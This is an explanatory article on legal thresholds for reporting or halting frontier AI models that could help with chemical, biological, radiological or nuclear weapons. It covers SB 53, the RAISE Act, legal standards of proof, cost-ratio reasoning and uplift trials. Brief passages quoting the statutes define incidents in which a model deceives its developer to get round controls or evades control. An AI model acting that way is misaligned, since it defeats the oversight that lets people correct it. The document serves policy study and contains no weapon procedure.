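# Reporting and intervention thresholds for AI systems that could help people make weapons

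## What these thresholds are and the terms they use

Reporting and intervention thresholds for AI are rules that set when a company must tell a government about a dangerous AI system and when the government may restrict or halt that system. They apply to the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and cover very large harms, including those from mass-casualty weapons. The first American state law of this kind is California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as a pared-down successor to SB 1047, a bill Newsom vetoed the year before.

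Suppose a California AI company is three weeks from releasing a new model. It has tested volunteers with no training in biology on exercises that stand in for parts of making a biological weapon. Half had the model, half had only the internet, and the half with the model did clearly better. But the trial was small, the exercises left out much of what a real attempt would involve, and people inside the company disagree about how much weight to give the result. Whom must the company tell, and how sure must it be first? Who, if anyone, may stop the release?

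SB 53 probably requires less here than a newcomer would expect. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the act, which requires a company with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment, including the results, by the time it releases the model. The company must also follow its own safety framework. If it promised extra safeguards in that framework for a model this capable and skips them, the state's Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, so an official might learn of the result that way.

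But a worrying test result does not by itself oblige anyone to alert the state. The duty to report promptly attaches to a "critical safety incident", and the act lists four:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- death or injury after someone gains unauthorized access to, alters or steals the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it learned in training);
- death or injury after loss of control of the model;
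- a model's use of deception to get round its own developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The laboratory's trial is none of these. An employee who works on such risks may still report it to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish her for doing so. SB 53 gives no official the power to halt the release. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create that power. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a licensed outside evaluator that must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary of Commerce, who would then consider an emergency order.

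### Uplift, CBRN and frontier models

The laboratory tried to measure uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task with an AI system, compared with the same person without it. If *p*₁ is the chance with the system and *p*₀ the chance without it, uplift is *p*₁ − *p*₀. In a hypothetical example, someone's chance rises from 2% to 6%, which is an increase of four percentage points but also a tripling. These descriptions sound very different, so it matters which one a company or an official means.

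A person without the system still has search engines, textbooks and perhaps a helpful acquaintance. A model may therefore provide almost no uplift if it only repeats a textbook accurately, but a good deal if it can identify why the person's last attempt failed.

SB 53 uses the phrase "expert-level assistance" rather than "uplift". The phrase describes the quality of the help but not how much difference it makes. Expert-level advice may make little difference to someone who already has a doctorate in the subject, while mediocre but patient advice could help a beginner continue past the point where he would have given up.

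CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the four types of weapon named in SB 53. Chemical weapons poison people. Biological weapons use living agents or the toxins they make. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, whereas nuclear weapons cause one.

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model is trained on a broad set of data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many different tasks. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, and a model's training computation is the total number of operations used to train it. Under SB 53, this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that the developer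 makes to an existing model. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would need to run continuously for about 116 days to reach 10^26.

This figure measures the computing power used to train a model. The law can therefore cover a model without evidence that it knows any biology, while leaving out a smaller model that has dangerous knowledge. In the findings at the start of SB 53, California's legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

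### The four parts of a rule

Every rule in this field has to specify whom it covers, what harm it concerns, how much evidence triggers it and what happens then. The reporting duty in New York's RAISE Act, the state's counterpart to SB 53, is an example. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the duty covers frontier developers generally, meaning anyone who trains a model above the 10^26 line, if the model has a connection to New York. The harm is a critical safety incident. The duty applies once the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts that support a reasonable belief in one, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The company must then report to a state office within 72 hours.

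A legislature can change any one of these and get a very different law. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a House bill, the American AI Security Act, that would require no initial evidence of danger. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to every covered model before release, and the agency would check for dangers including help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Our imaginary laboratory would then not have to decide whether its trial was alarming enough to report.

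Under the AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, the same laboratory would have nothing to report, because a trial with volunteers is clearly structured testing, which the bill excludes. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown, but an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.

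Consequences also differ in severity. A report takes staff time and reveals some of what the company would otherwise keep secret. A safeguard, such as a filter that blocks certain questions or a limit on who may use the model, loses the company customers. A halt takes the product away. SB 53 requires reports, and it requires large developers to apply whatever safeguards their own frameworks contain. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a co-author of the FRONTIER Act, proposed in November 2026 to go further and let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards.

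### The ladder of proof

The AI laws describe evidence in terms that American courts and agencies have long used. These are the usual standards, from weakest to strongest.

| Standard | What it takes | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to suspect | Specific facts that point to a possible wrong, even if an innocent explanation is just as likely | A bank clerk notices that a customer keeps splitting his cash into deposits just under the sum that the bank must report |
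| Reasonable belief | Facts that would lead a sensible person in the same position to think the thing true | A man defends himself by force because someone with a raised knife has just threatened him |
| Probable cause | A fair probability, resting on facts that a judge can examine | A judge signs a warrant to search a garage after two witnesses describe stolen goods inside |
| Preponderance of the evidence | More likely than not | A court awards damages to a driver because her account of a collision is somewhat more credible than the other driver's |
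| Clear and convincing evidence | High probability and a firm conviction | A court permanently ends a parent's legal rights over a child |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable explanation left except guilt | A jury convicts a defendant of murder |

Preponderance is the only standard that translates neatly into a number, which is anything above 50%. Judges have mostly declined to put percentages on the others. The order of the lower standards is also less settled than it looks in a table, since courts have disagreed about whether "reason to believe" is easier to meet than probable cause or is the same test worded differently.

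Suspicion, reasonable belief and probable cause usually govern a first step, such as filing a report or searching a building, taken before the other side has responded. Preponderance and the two standards above it normally apply at a hearing or trial, after both sides have presented their evidence. So when an AI law makes a report depend on "reasonable belief", the test is what the company knew at the time. The company would still have been right to report even if it later turned out that nothing had happened.

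SB 53 uses several of these standards to make it easy for whistleblowers to raise a concern and hard for companies to punish them for it. An employee who uses the company's own anonymous channel needs only a good-faith, or honest, belief that there is a danger. To be protected when she goes to the Attorney General, she needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act. If the company dismisses her and she sues, she must show by a preponderance of the evidence that unlawful retaliation contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

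### Catastrophic risk in SB 53

SB 53 defines the harm that it concerns under the name "catastrophic risk". The term covers a "foreseeable and material risk" of a very large harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage and losses above $1 billion. The risk must be that the developer's own handling of a frontier model (building it, storing it, using it or deploying it) will contribute materially to that harm. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of the following:

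- give "expert-level assistance" to someone who is making or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- act, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft (including theft by false pretense) if a human had done it;
- evade the control of its developer or its user.

The act then excludes some risks. It does not count information from a model if the public can already get it, in substantially similar form, from a source other than a foundation model, so finding the same answer on another chatbot does not meet this exclusion. The act also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage to property.

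The statute requires one of the listed kinds of incident and also a minimum number of casualties or amount of property damage, although Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists the casualty figure and the kinds of incident as though any one of them were enough. A model that gives expert-level help toward a weapon that could injure at most ten people does not pose a catastrophic risk under the statute, unless the same incident could also destroy more than $1 billion in property. Five separate attacks with twenty victims each would not qualify on casualties either, because the statute counts casualties per incident.

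"Foreseeable and material" describes a risk but does not specify how strong the evidence for it must be. SB 53 defines neither word. In ordinary legal use, a risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the company's position would anticipate it, and material if it is large enough to matter to a decision. Suppose a company knows from long records that one hazard has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a hundred people, and suspects from one small trial that another has a one-in-five chance of doing so. The suspected risk is larger, but the evidence for it is much weaker. A law that named only "a foreseeable and material risk" would leave open whether the company must act on the suspicion, so another part of the rule has to set the evidentiary standard.

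The laboratory's trial addresses only the part of this definition that concerns the quality of the model's assistance. It gives no direct evidence on whether anyone would make a real attempt, whether that person could complete the steps that the exercises left out, or whether the result could hurt more than 50 people at once. Staff would have to judge those points on other grounds before they could call the risk catastrophic under the statute.

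The definition is narrower than the one the bill's sponsors started with. *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists amendments that legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. They folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and share values, and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to cases where harm has resulted. That last change is partly why a frightening test result that hurts nobody does not trigger an incident report in California.

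The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) repeats this text's casualty and property figures, single-incident condition and main exclusions almost word for word, but rewrites the weapons clause.

As of December 2026, SB 53 is in force, having taken effect in January, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's similar SB 315 will take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the AI Kill Switch Act, the American AI Security Act and the FRONTIER Act are only proposals before Congress, and Trahan is still reworking the FRONTIER Act, so far without her Republican co-author's agreement.

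## Why graver harm is said to justify weaker proof

People who defend low thresholds for AI weapons risks usually argue that a missed warning could do far more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm wastes some of a company's staff time or delays a product, whereas a missed warning might lead to thousands of deaths. They say it therefore makes sense to act even when the danger is unlikely or poorly proven. American judges accepted a version of this argument in pollution cases of the 1970s, and the Supreme Court limited it in 1980.

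### The cost-ratio rule

Let *p* be the probability that the harm will happen if nobody acts, *L* the size of the loss in dollars, *e* the share of the harm that the action would prevent, and *C* the cost of acting. Acting avoids an expected loss of *p* × *e* × *L*. It is worth the cost when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*, or in other words when *p* > *C* / (*e* × *L*).

The right-hand side of the second version is the lowest probability at which someone should act. It falls as the loss grows and rises as the action becomes more expensive or less effective. Judge Learned Hand made a similar comparison in 1947 to decide whether a barge owner had been careless.

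To apply the rule to weapons, officials have to convert deaths into dollars. US transport regulators value each avoided death at roughly $13 million. At that value, 50 deaths come to $650 million, not far below SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage, and a $1 trillion harm corresponds to about 75,000 deaths.

Suppose that a report costs a company $100,000 in staff time and legal advice, that suspending a model costs $5 billion, and that either action would prevent all of the harm (*e* = 1). These figures are illustrations, not estimates for any real model. The required probabilities are then:

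| Action | Against a $1 billion harm | Against a $1 trillion harm |
|---|---|---|
| Report costing $100,000 | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| Suspension costing $5 billion | Never worth it | 0.5% |

The suspension is never justified for the smaller harm because it costs five times as much as the disaster it would prevent. For the larger harm, it is justified only at a probability 50,000 times as high as the one that justifies a report. Reporting and halting therefore need different thresholds. A legislature that used one threshold for both would either lose useful reports or allow officials to halt models on very weak evidence.

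Setting *e* at 1 overstates the effect of a report, which prevents harm only if somebody reads it and acts on it. If only one report in a hundred leads to action that stops the harm, the threshold for reporting a possible $1 billion harm rises from 0.01% to 1%. A suspension can also fail, because attackers may switch to a competitor's model or a copy already on the internet. If a suspension prevents only a fifth of a $1 trillion harm, its threshold rises from 0.5% to 2.5%.

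A single *p* also covers two kinds of doubt. Suppose one team thinks there is a 20% chance that a model gives attackers real help and, if it does, a 2% chance that someone uses it to cause mass casualties, so its *p* is 0.4%. Another team has firm evidence that its model helps attackers and puts the chance of mass casualties at 0.4%. The formula gives the same result for both, but a court might accept the second team's small, well-supported risk as grounds for action and refuse to act on the first team's conjecture.

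### Reserve Mining, Ethyl and Benzene

The Eighth Circuit's *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975) concerned an iron-ore plant in Silver Bay, Minnesota, that put about 67,000 tons of waste into Lake Superior every day. The waste contained fibers resembling asbestos, which causes cancer in workers who inhale it. Nobody knew whether swallowing it also caused cancer. A study commissioned by the trial court found virtually no fibers from the plant in tissue from dead Duluth residents who had drunk the lake water for at least 15 years. A court-appointed expert, Dr. Brown, testified that he could not predict any cancers, but that as a physician he wanted the fibers out of the water.

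The appeals court conceded that harm was not "more likely than not". It still ordered the company to stop the discharges, because a "reasonable medical concern" was enough to make them a danger under federal water law. But it overturned the trial judge's order to close the plant at once. The plant had employed 3,367 people in 1970, and the company was offering to spend $243 million to move its waste onto land and filter its air emissions. The court gave it a reasonable time to do so, but required immediate steps on the plant's airborne dust, where the evidence of harm was better. The judges never wrote down a cost ratio, but their decision was consistent with one, since they treated the evidence on the discharges as strong enough to require a phased clean-up but too weak to justify an immediate shutdown.

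A year earlier, the same court had sounded much stricter about proof when it let the plant keep running during the appeal. It held that "unknowns may not be substituted for proof". Justice Douglas (1974) quoted that line in protest when the Supreme Court left the decision in place.

The fullest statement of the argument is in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a case about lead in gasoline. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to restrict a fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger" public health. The agency found a "significant risk of harm" and ordered refiners to cut lead over five years. Manufacturers argued that the agency needed proof of actual harm, or at least proof that harm was probable. Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for five of the nine judges, rejected both demands. He reasoned that danger combines probability and severity, so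 the risk that justifies regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Likewise, doubling *L* in the formula halves the required *p*.

Wright also considered the consequences of acting. Another part of the same act required the agency to find an actual "adverse effect" before starting a nationwide program of air standards. He thought this stricter test reasonable because the program would cause so much disruption.

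Judge Malcolm Wilkey, in dissent, wanted scientific proof of the chain from lead in a fuel tank to lead in a person's blood. The agency had claimed that a significant portion of urban adults were overexposed, but a study of 1,935 people in seven cities had found at most three with elevated levels, and the agency had not explained why it preferred other studies. Wilkey's complaint has force even if one accepts Wright's rule, because an official who need not prove harm should still explain how he chose his evidence.

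The Ethyl and Reserve Mining decisions are not fully independent. Wright first set out his view in a dissent from an earlier ruling in Ethyl. The Eighth Circuit borrowed from that dissent in Reserve Mining, and Wright then cited Reserve Mining as support in his majority opinion in Ethyl.

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, usually called the Benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one without showing that ten was dangerous. It relied on a general policy that no level of a cancer-causing substance is safe, which left the industry to prove otherwise. The Court rejected the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that the agency must first show that a significant risk more likely than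 not exists.

In Stevens's view, a risk could be "significant" without being probable. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly too small to count, but that a reasonable person might act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing gasoline vapor. He also allowed the agency to make cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and to require monitoring and medical tests even where exposure was below the limit, to check whether it had set the limit correctly.

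Wright and Stevens agreed that a small chance of a grave harm can be enough, but they disagreed about the role of conjecture. Under Stevens's test, the scientists with firm evidence of a 0.4% risk could argue that it was significant. Those who saw only a 20% chance that their model helped attackers at all would probably fail the test, however many lives were at stake.

It is unclear how far Benzene would constrain an AI law. Only three justices joined the passage on the burden of proof. A fourth, Lewis Powell, would also have required the costs of a rule to bear a reasonable relation to its expected benefits, according to ELR's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*. All of these judges were interpreting particular statutes, and Stevens acknowledged that Congress had sometimes made industry prove that a toxic substance was safe. Congress could do the same for AI. However,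 Stevens also noted that Congress had refused to let the Secretary of Labor shut down plants unilaterally over an imminent danger.

A requirement to show significant risk is hardest to meet where nobody has collected the data. The U.S. Department of Justice described one such case, involving dust in cottonseed oil mills. In 1985, the Secretary of Labor found too little evidence that workers faced a significant risk that tighter exposure limits could substantially reduce. Yet the medical experts had unanimously recommended medical surveillance of the workers, partly to gather that evidence. AI developers and officials are in a similar position, and a light reporting duty could produce the evidence needed for a later decision to halt.

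### Unlimited losses, unknown odds and the costs of caution

Reserve Mining and Ethyl are cautious applications of the precautionary principle. The version that governments adopted at Rio de Janeiro in 1992 holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require whoever introduces a technology to prove that it is safe. Critics have raised several objections to the principle that also apply to the cost-ratio rule.

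Some of the feared losses have no obvious upper limit. If *L* is infinite, the threshold *C* / (*e* × *L*) is zero, and any suspicion would justify any measure. The simplest solution is to use a large but finite number. With *L* at $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, a $5 billion suspension is justified only if the probability is at least 0.005%. Halting a model could also be a mistake, because the model might have helped prevent some other catastrophe. If the losses on both sides are infinite, the comparison gives no answer.

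A legislature could also set a floor and ignore any probability below it, as Stevens did with his glass of water. But a tiny risk to each person can add up across a population. If 300 million people each took one such drink a day, his one-in-a-billion odds would imply about 110 deaths a year. For a weapons attack, the floor should therefore apply to the probability of the whole disaster, not to one person's chance of dying in it. Regulators in other fields set such limits, but they disagree widely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion.

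It may also be impossible to estimate *p* for something that has never happened. Koessler and colleagues call this the main limitation of using risk estimates for AI. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the other relevant information is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence about who might want to misuse them. Companies also have a reason to underestimate the risk if a high estimate would delay a product.

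Breaking an attack into stages and asking separate experts about each, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, makes the result harder to steer but does not remove the uncertainty. Suppose an attack has five stages, all of which must succeed. An expert who gives each stage a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, arrives at about 3% overall, while one who gives each 20% arrives at about 0.03%. They disagree only modestly about any single stage, but their totals differ about a hundredfold and fall on opposite sides of the 0.5% threshold for a suspension.

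Still, an official applying the rule only needs to know whether *p* is above the threshold, not its exact value. Both experts' totals are above the 0.01% at which a report was worth making, so they could agree to report while disagreeing about a suspension. The objection is therefore much more serious for a suspension than for a report.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, has also objected that precaution itself harms people. If regulators keep a useful drug off the market because it might be dangerous, some patients die who would have lived. If officials had to avoid every serious risk, they could neither ban the drug nor allow it. The steelworkers' union in Reserve Mining similarly argued that long unemployment might damage its members' health more certainly than the lake water would. The Eighth Circuit found this somewhat persuasive.

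The cost-ratio rule can account for Sunstein's point if *C* includes everyone's losses, not just the developer's. If a $5 billion suspension also delayed $20 billion of medical research, the threshold for a $1 trillion harm would rise from 0.5% to 2.5%. Officials may leave such losses out because nobody can name the patients whom an earlier discovery would have saved.

### The case that early biorisk rules were premature

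In early 2024 some American policy writers argued that governments were already overreacting to the danger of AI-assisted biological weapons. *The Shift in Rhetoric on AI and Biothreats*, published by ITIF, a technology think tank in Washington, recalled that in 2023 experts had warned that chatbots would make bioterrorism "horrifyingly easy" and some had called for a ban on open-source language models. It then cited newer studies by RAND, a research institute, which had concluded that the current generation of models did not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state group, and by OpenAI, which had found that GPT-4 gave at most mild uplift. ITIF concluded that the early proposals would have stifled innovation without making anyone safer from biological attack.

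In Hyperdimensional's *AI Biorisk*, the policy writer Dean Ball shared these doubts about the evidence, but his main argument was about where to intervene. Software spreads easily, and people planning an attack will not comply with an AI standard. To keep models away from them, a government would have to remove open models and scientific datasets from the internet, which would greatly harm research and free expression. Making a weapon also takes equipment and materials, which governments can control more easily. Ball therefore proposed measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and checking the customers of automated laboratories. In terms of the formula, ITIF thought *p* was low, and Ball agreed but also thought *e* was low and *C* very high.

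Later events weakened the first of these arguments. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress what AI systems might be able to do in two or three years, and ITIF answered this forecast with tests of models that already existed. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model gave meaningful help toward CBRN weapons. Uplift trials since then have given mixed results. Anthropic's doubts do not prove that the model was dangerous, but they show that the question was still open when ITIF treated it as nearly settled.

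The argument in Hyperdimensional about where to intervene does not depend on models being weak. It becomes stronger if people can freely download a model as capable as the one a government wants to halt, and weaker while the most capable models are available only through companies that can filter requests. It is a weak objection to reporting, which removes nothing from the internet. Ball himself complained that Anthropic had cited research on the danger that the company would not share with the public, and a duty to report would at least give such research to an official.

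### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Companies could in principle apply the cost-ratio rule directly, by estimating the risk from each new model and stopping when it is too high. Koessler and colleagues, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, advise against relying on this yet. They distinguish risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A risk threshold limits the likelihood of a given harm, for example by requiring that a model not raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than one in ten thousand. A capability threshold names something that a model can do, such as guiding a beginner through the difficult parts of making a biological weapon. The risk threshold addresses what people care about, but evaluators can test for a capability much more reliably.

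Koessler and colleagues propose combining risk thresholds with capability thresholds. A company, or preferably a regulator, first decides how much risk is acceptable. Analysts then build a risk model of the steps that lead from a capability to a harm, and use it to estimate the level of capability at which the risk would become too high. That level becomes the everyday trigger for safeguards. Koessler and colleagues want the estimates to inform the choice of trigger but not determine it, because the estimates are still so poor.

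Even so, this would change how companies work. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, developers mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a disaster and paid little attention to how likely that was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict, because other obstacles may stop an attacker. They can also be inconsistent, so a company might tolerate far more risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons.

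Whoever sets a risk threshold has several choices to make:

- **Absolute or relative increase.** Koessler and colleagues prefer absolute figures, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.
- **Period.** A limit on the harm expected within 12 months would leave out a weapon that takes several years to develop.
- **Baseline.** A company might compare its model with a world that has no AI or with one in which rivals' models are already on sale. If it may also count the models that it expects its rivals to release, each company can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

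Many industries use two risk thresholds. An activity may not go ahead if its risk is above the upper one. If the risk falls between the two, the operator must keep reducing it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Koessler and colleagues suggest that an AI company that crosses a risk threshold might have to notify a regulator, which may or may not have the power to veto the release. A legislature could therefore require a report at the lower threshold and allow a suspension only at the upper one. This arrangement makes sense because a suspension is more burdensome than a report.

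SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk meets only half of this standard for a risk threshold, because it gives figures for the severity of the harm but not for its likelihood.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) builds on this work. It finds that capability thresholds are still the most common kind in companies' safety frameworks, and it repeats the advice to start with a small number of risk scenarios. It also recommends, following British government guidance, that a risk threshold be specific enough for several evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed it. The two experts who put the same attack at 3% and at 0.03% would fail that test. Evaluators could easily fail it with a capability threshold too, if the threshold were a phrase such as "expert-level assistance" that they had to interpret themselves.

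## How weapons uplift is measured, and when developers act on doubt

Researchers measure weapons uplift in three main ways. They test what a model knows, ask people to plan an attack on paper with and without a model, or put novices in a laboratory and count how many complete a harmless substitute for the real work. Results have differed widely between methods. Two studies from February 2026 found that AI made novices about four times as accurate on biology problems at a computer, but did not significantly raise the share who could complete a sequence of laboratory tasks. Companies have to decide whether to release models while the evidence conflicts. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each applied stronger safeguards to a model without having concluded that it was dangerous.

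### Tests of knowledge, planning and laboratory skill

A knowledge test puts questions to the model alone. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, covers practical problems in virology laboratories. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on this test, even in their own specialties. Such tests are cheap, and companies can repeat them for every new model, but they don't measure what a user could do with the model's help. A beginner might not think of the right question, notice a wrong answer or manage the physical work.

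Zhang and colleagues tested people using AI models, but only on computer-based work. They gave 57 novices hard problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Some novices used several AI models, and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 2.63 to 6.87. The researchers had scores from experts using the internet for four of the tests, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three. The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were probably not using them as effectively as possible.

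That is strong evidence of uplift on written problems, but only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Some of the 57 also had experience testing language models, which an ordinary beginner would lack.

Planning trials, in which participants write a plan for obtaining or using a weapon and experts grade it, come closer to the crime itself. RAND ran the early trial that ITIF cited when it called the first biorisk proposals premature. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this trial had only 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023. Anthropic got a more worrying result in 2025 from a trial on acquiring biological weapons. Participants with Claude Opus 4 wrote plans that scored 2.53 times as high as those by participants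 with only the internet.

A single serious mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent plan, so a plan that scores 2.53 times as high is not 2.53 times as likely to work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model at the time, describes a trial in which five three-person teams planned a biological catastrophe with the model's help. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but all their plans had critical gaps. Nobody can ethically carry out such a plan to test it, so the experts' grades are the only measure of success.

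Laboratory trials test whether people can do the physical work. They are slow and expensive, and before 2026 the public ones had at most about ten participants or covered only short tasks. The trials use harmless materials for safety and usually supply the laboratory, which a real attacker would have to find or build.

### The 2026 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet without AI. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. From June to August 2025, both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour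 sessions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests turned off.

The five tasks were a measuring exercise, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and a final measurement. Together they modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group had produced each sample. Before the work began, the researchers registered completion of the three central tasks as the result by which they would judge the trial.

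Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), so measured uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points. But with only nine successes in total, the estimate is imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

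Other results tended to favor the AI group, which had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. This difference was just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was statistically significant. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. The researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed each step in 21 of the 22 cases.

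After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this sort. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies in that range if the model's assumptions hold. On the same assumptions, there was an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. Because this analysis was post hoc, it deserves less weight than the result they had registered, although other versions of the model gave broadly similar overall estimates.

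The participants' experience suggests why AI helped so little. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model. People with AI lost confidence in it as the weeks passed, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for assembling DNA, and beginners were unlikely to notice these errors. Heavy users of AI were not significantly more likely than light users to succeed at growing cells.

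*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, compares this trial with the computer study by Zhang and colleagues and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. That is plausible, but the studies recruited different people and their ratios measure different things. The computer study's ratio compares how accurately people answered questions, while the trial's compares how many people finished tasks that took days or weeks.

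The laboratory trial also covers only part of a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain restricted materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project, and AI might have helped more, or less, with those steps than with the tasks tested. The models tested are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that a frontier model could do.

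### How many people a trial needs

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to succeed. They chose the trial's size assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. They later calculated what a trial of this size could detect at the success rate they actually saw. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of finding a significant effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

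Statisticians call this chance the power of a trial, and they usually aim for at least 80%. With *p*₀ as the success rate without AI and *p*₁ as the rate with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For a rise from 5% to 10%, the formula gives (2.8)² × (0.0475 + 0.09) / 0.0025, or about 431 people in each group. A slightly more exact version gives 435, or 870 in all. Hong and colleagues had 153 participants, and under the same settings a trial of that size would detect such a rise only about one time in five.

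The number of participants needed grows quickly as success becomes rarer. Detecting a doubling from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 people in each group. If making a real weapon is much harder than the tasks in this trial, no affordable experiment could directly measure a doubling in the chance of success. Researchers can reduce the number of participants by measuring progress through intermediate steps, as Hong and colleagues did, but then someone has to judge how much more dangerous a person becomes by getting halfway.

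Showing that a model is harmless also takes a large trial. Suppose the true success rate is 5% with or without the model. A company would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a five-percentage-point increase.

### One result under two rules

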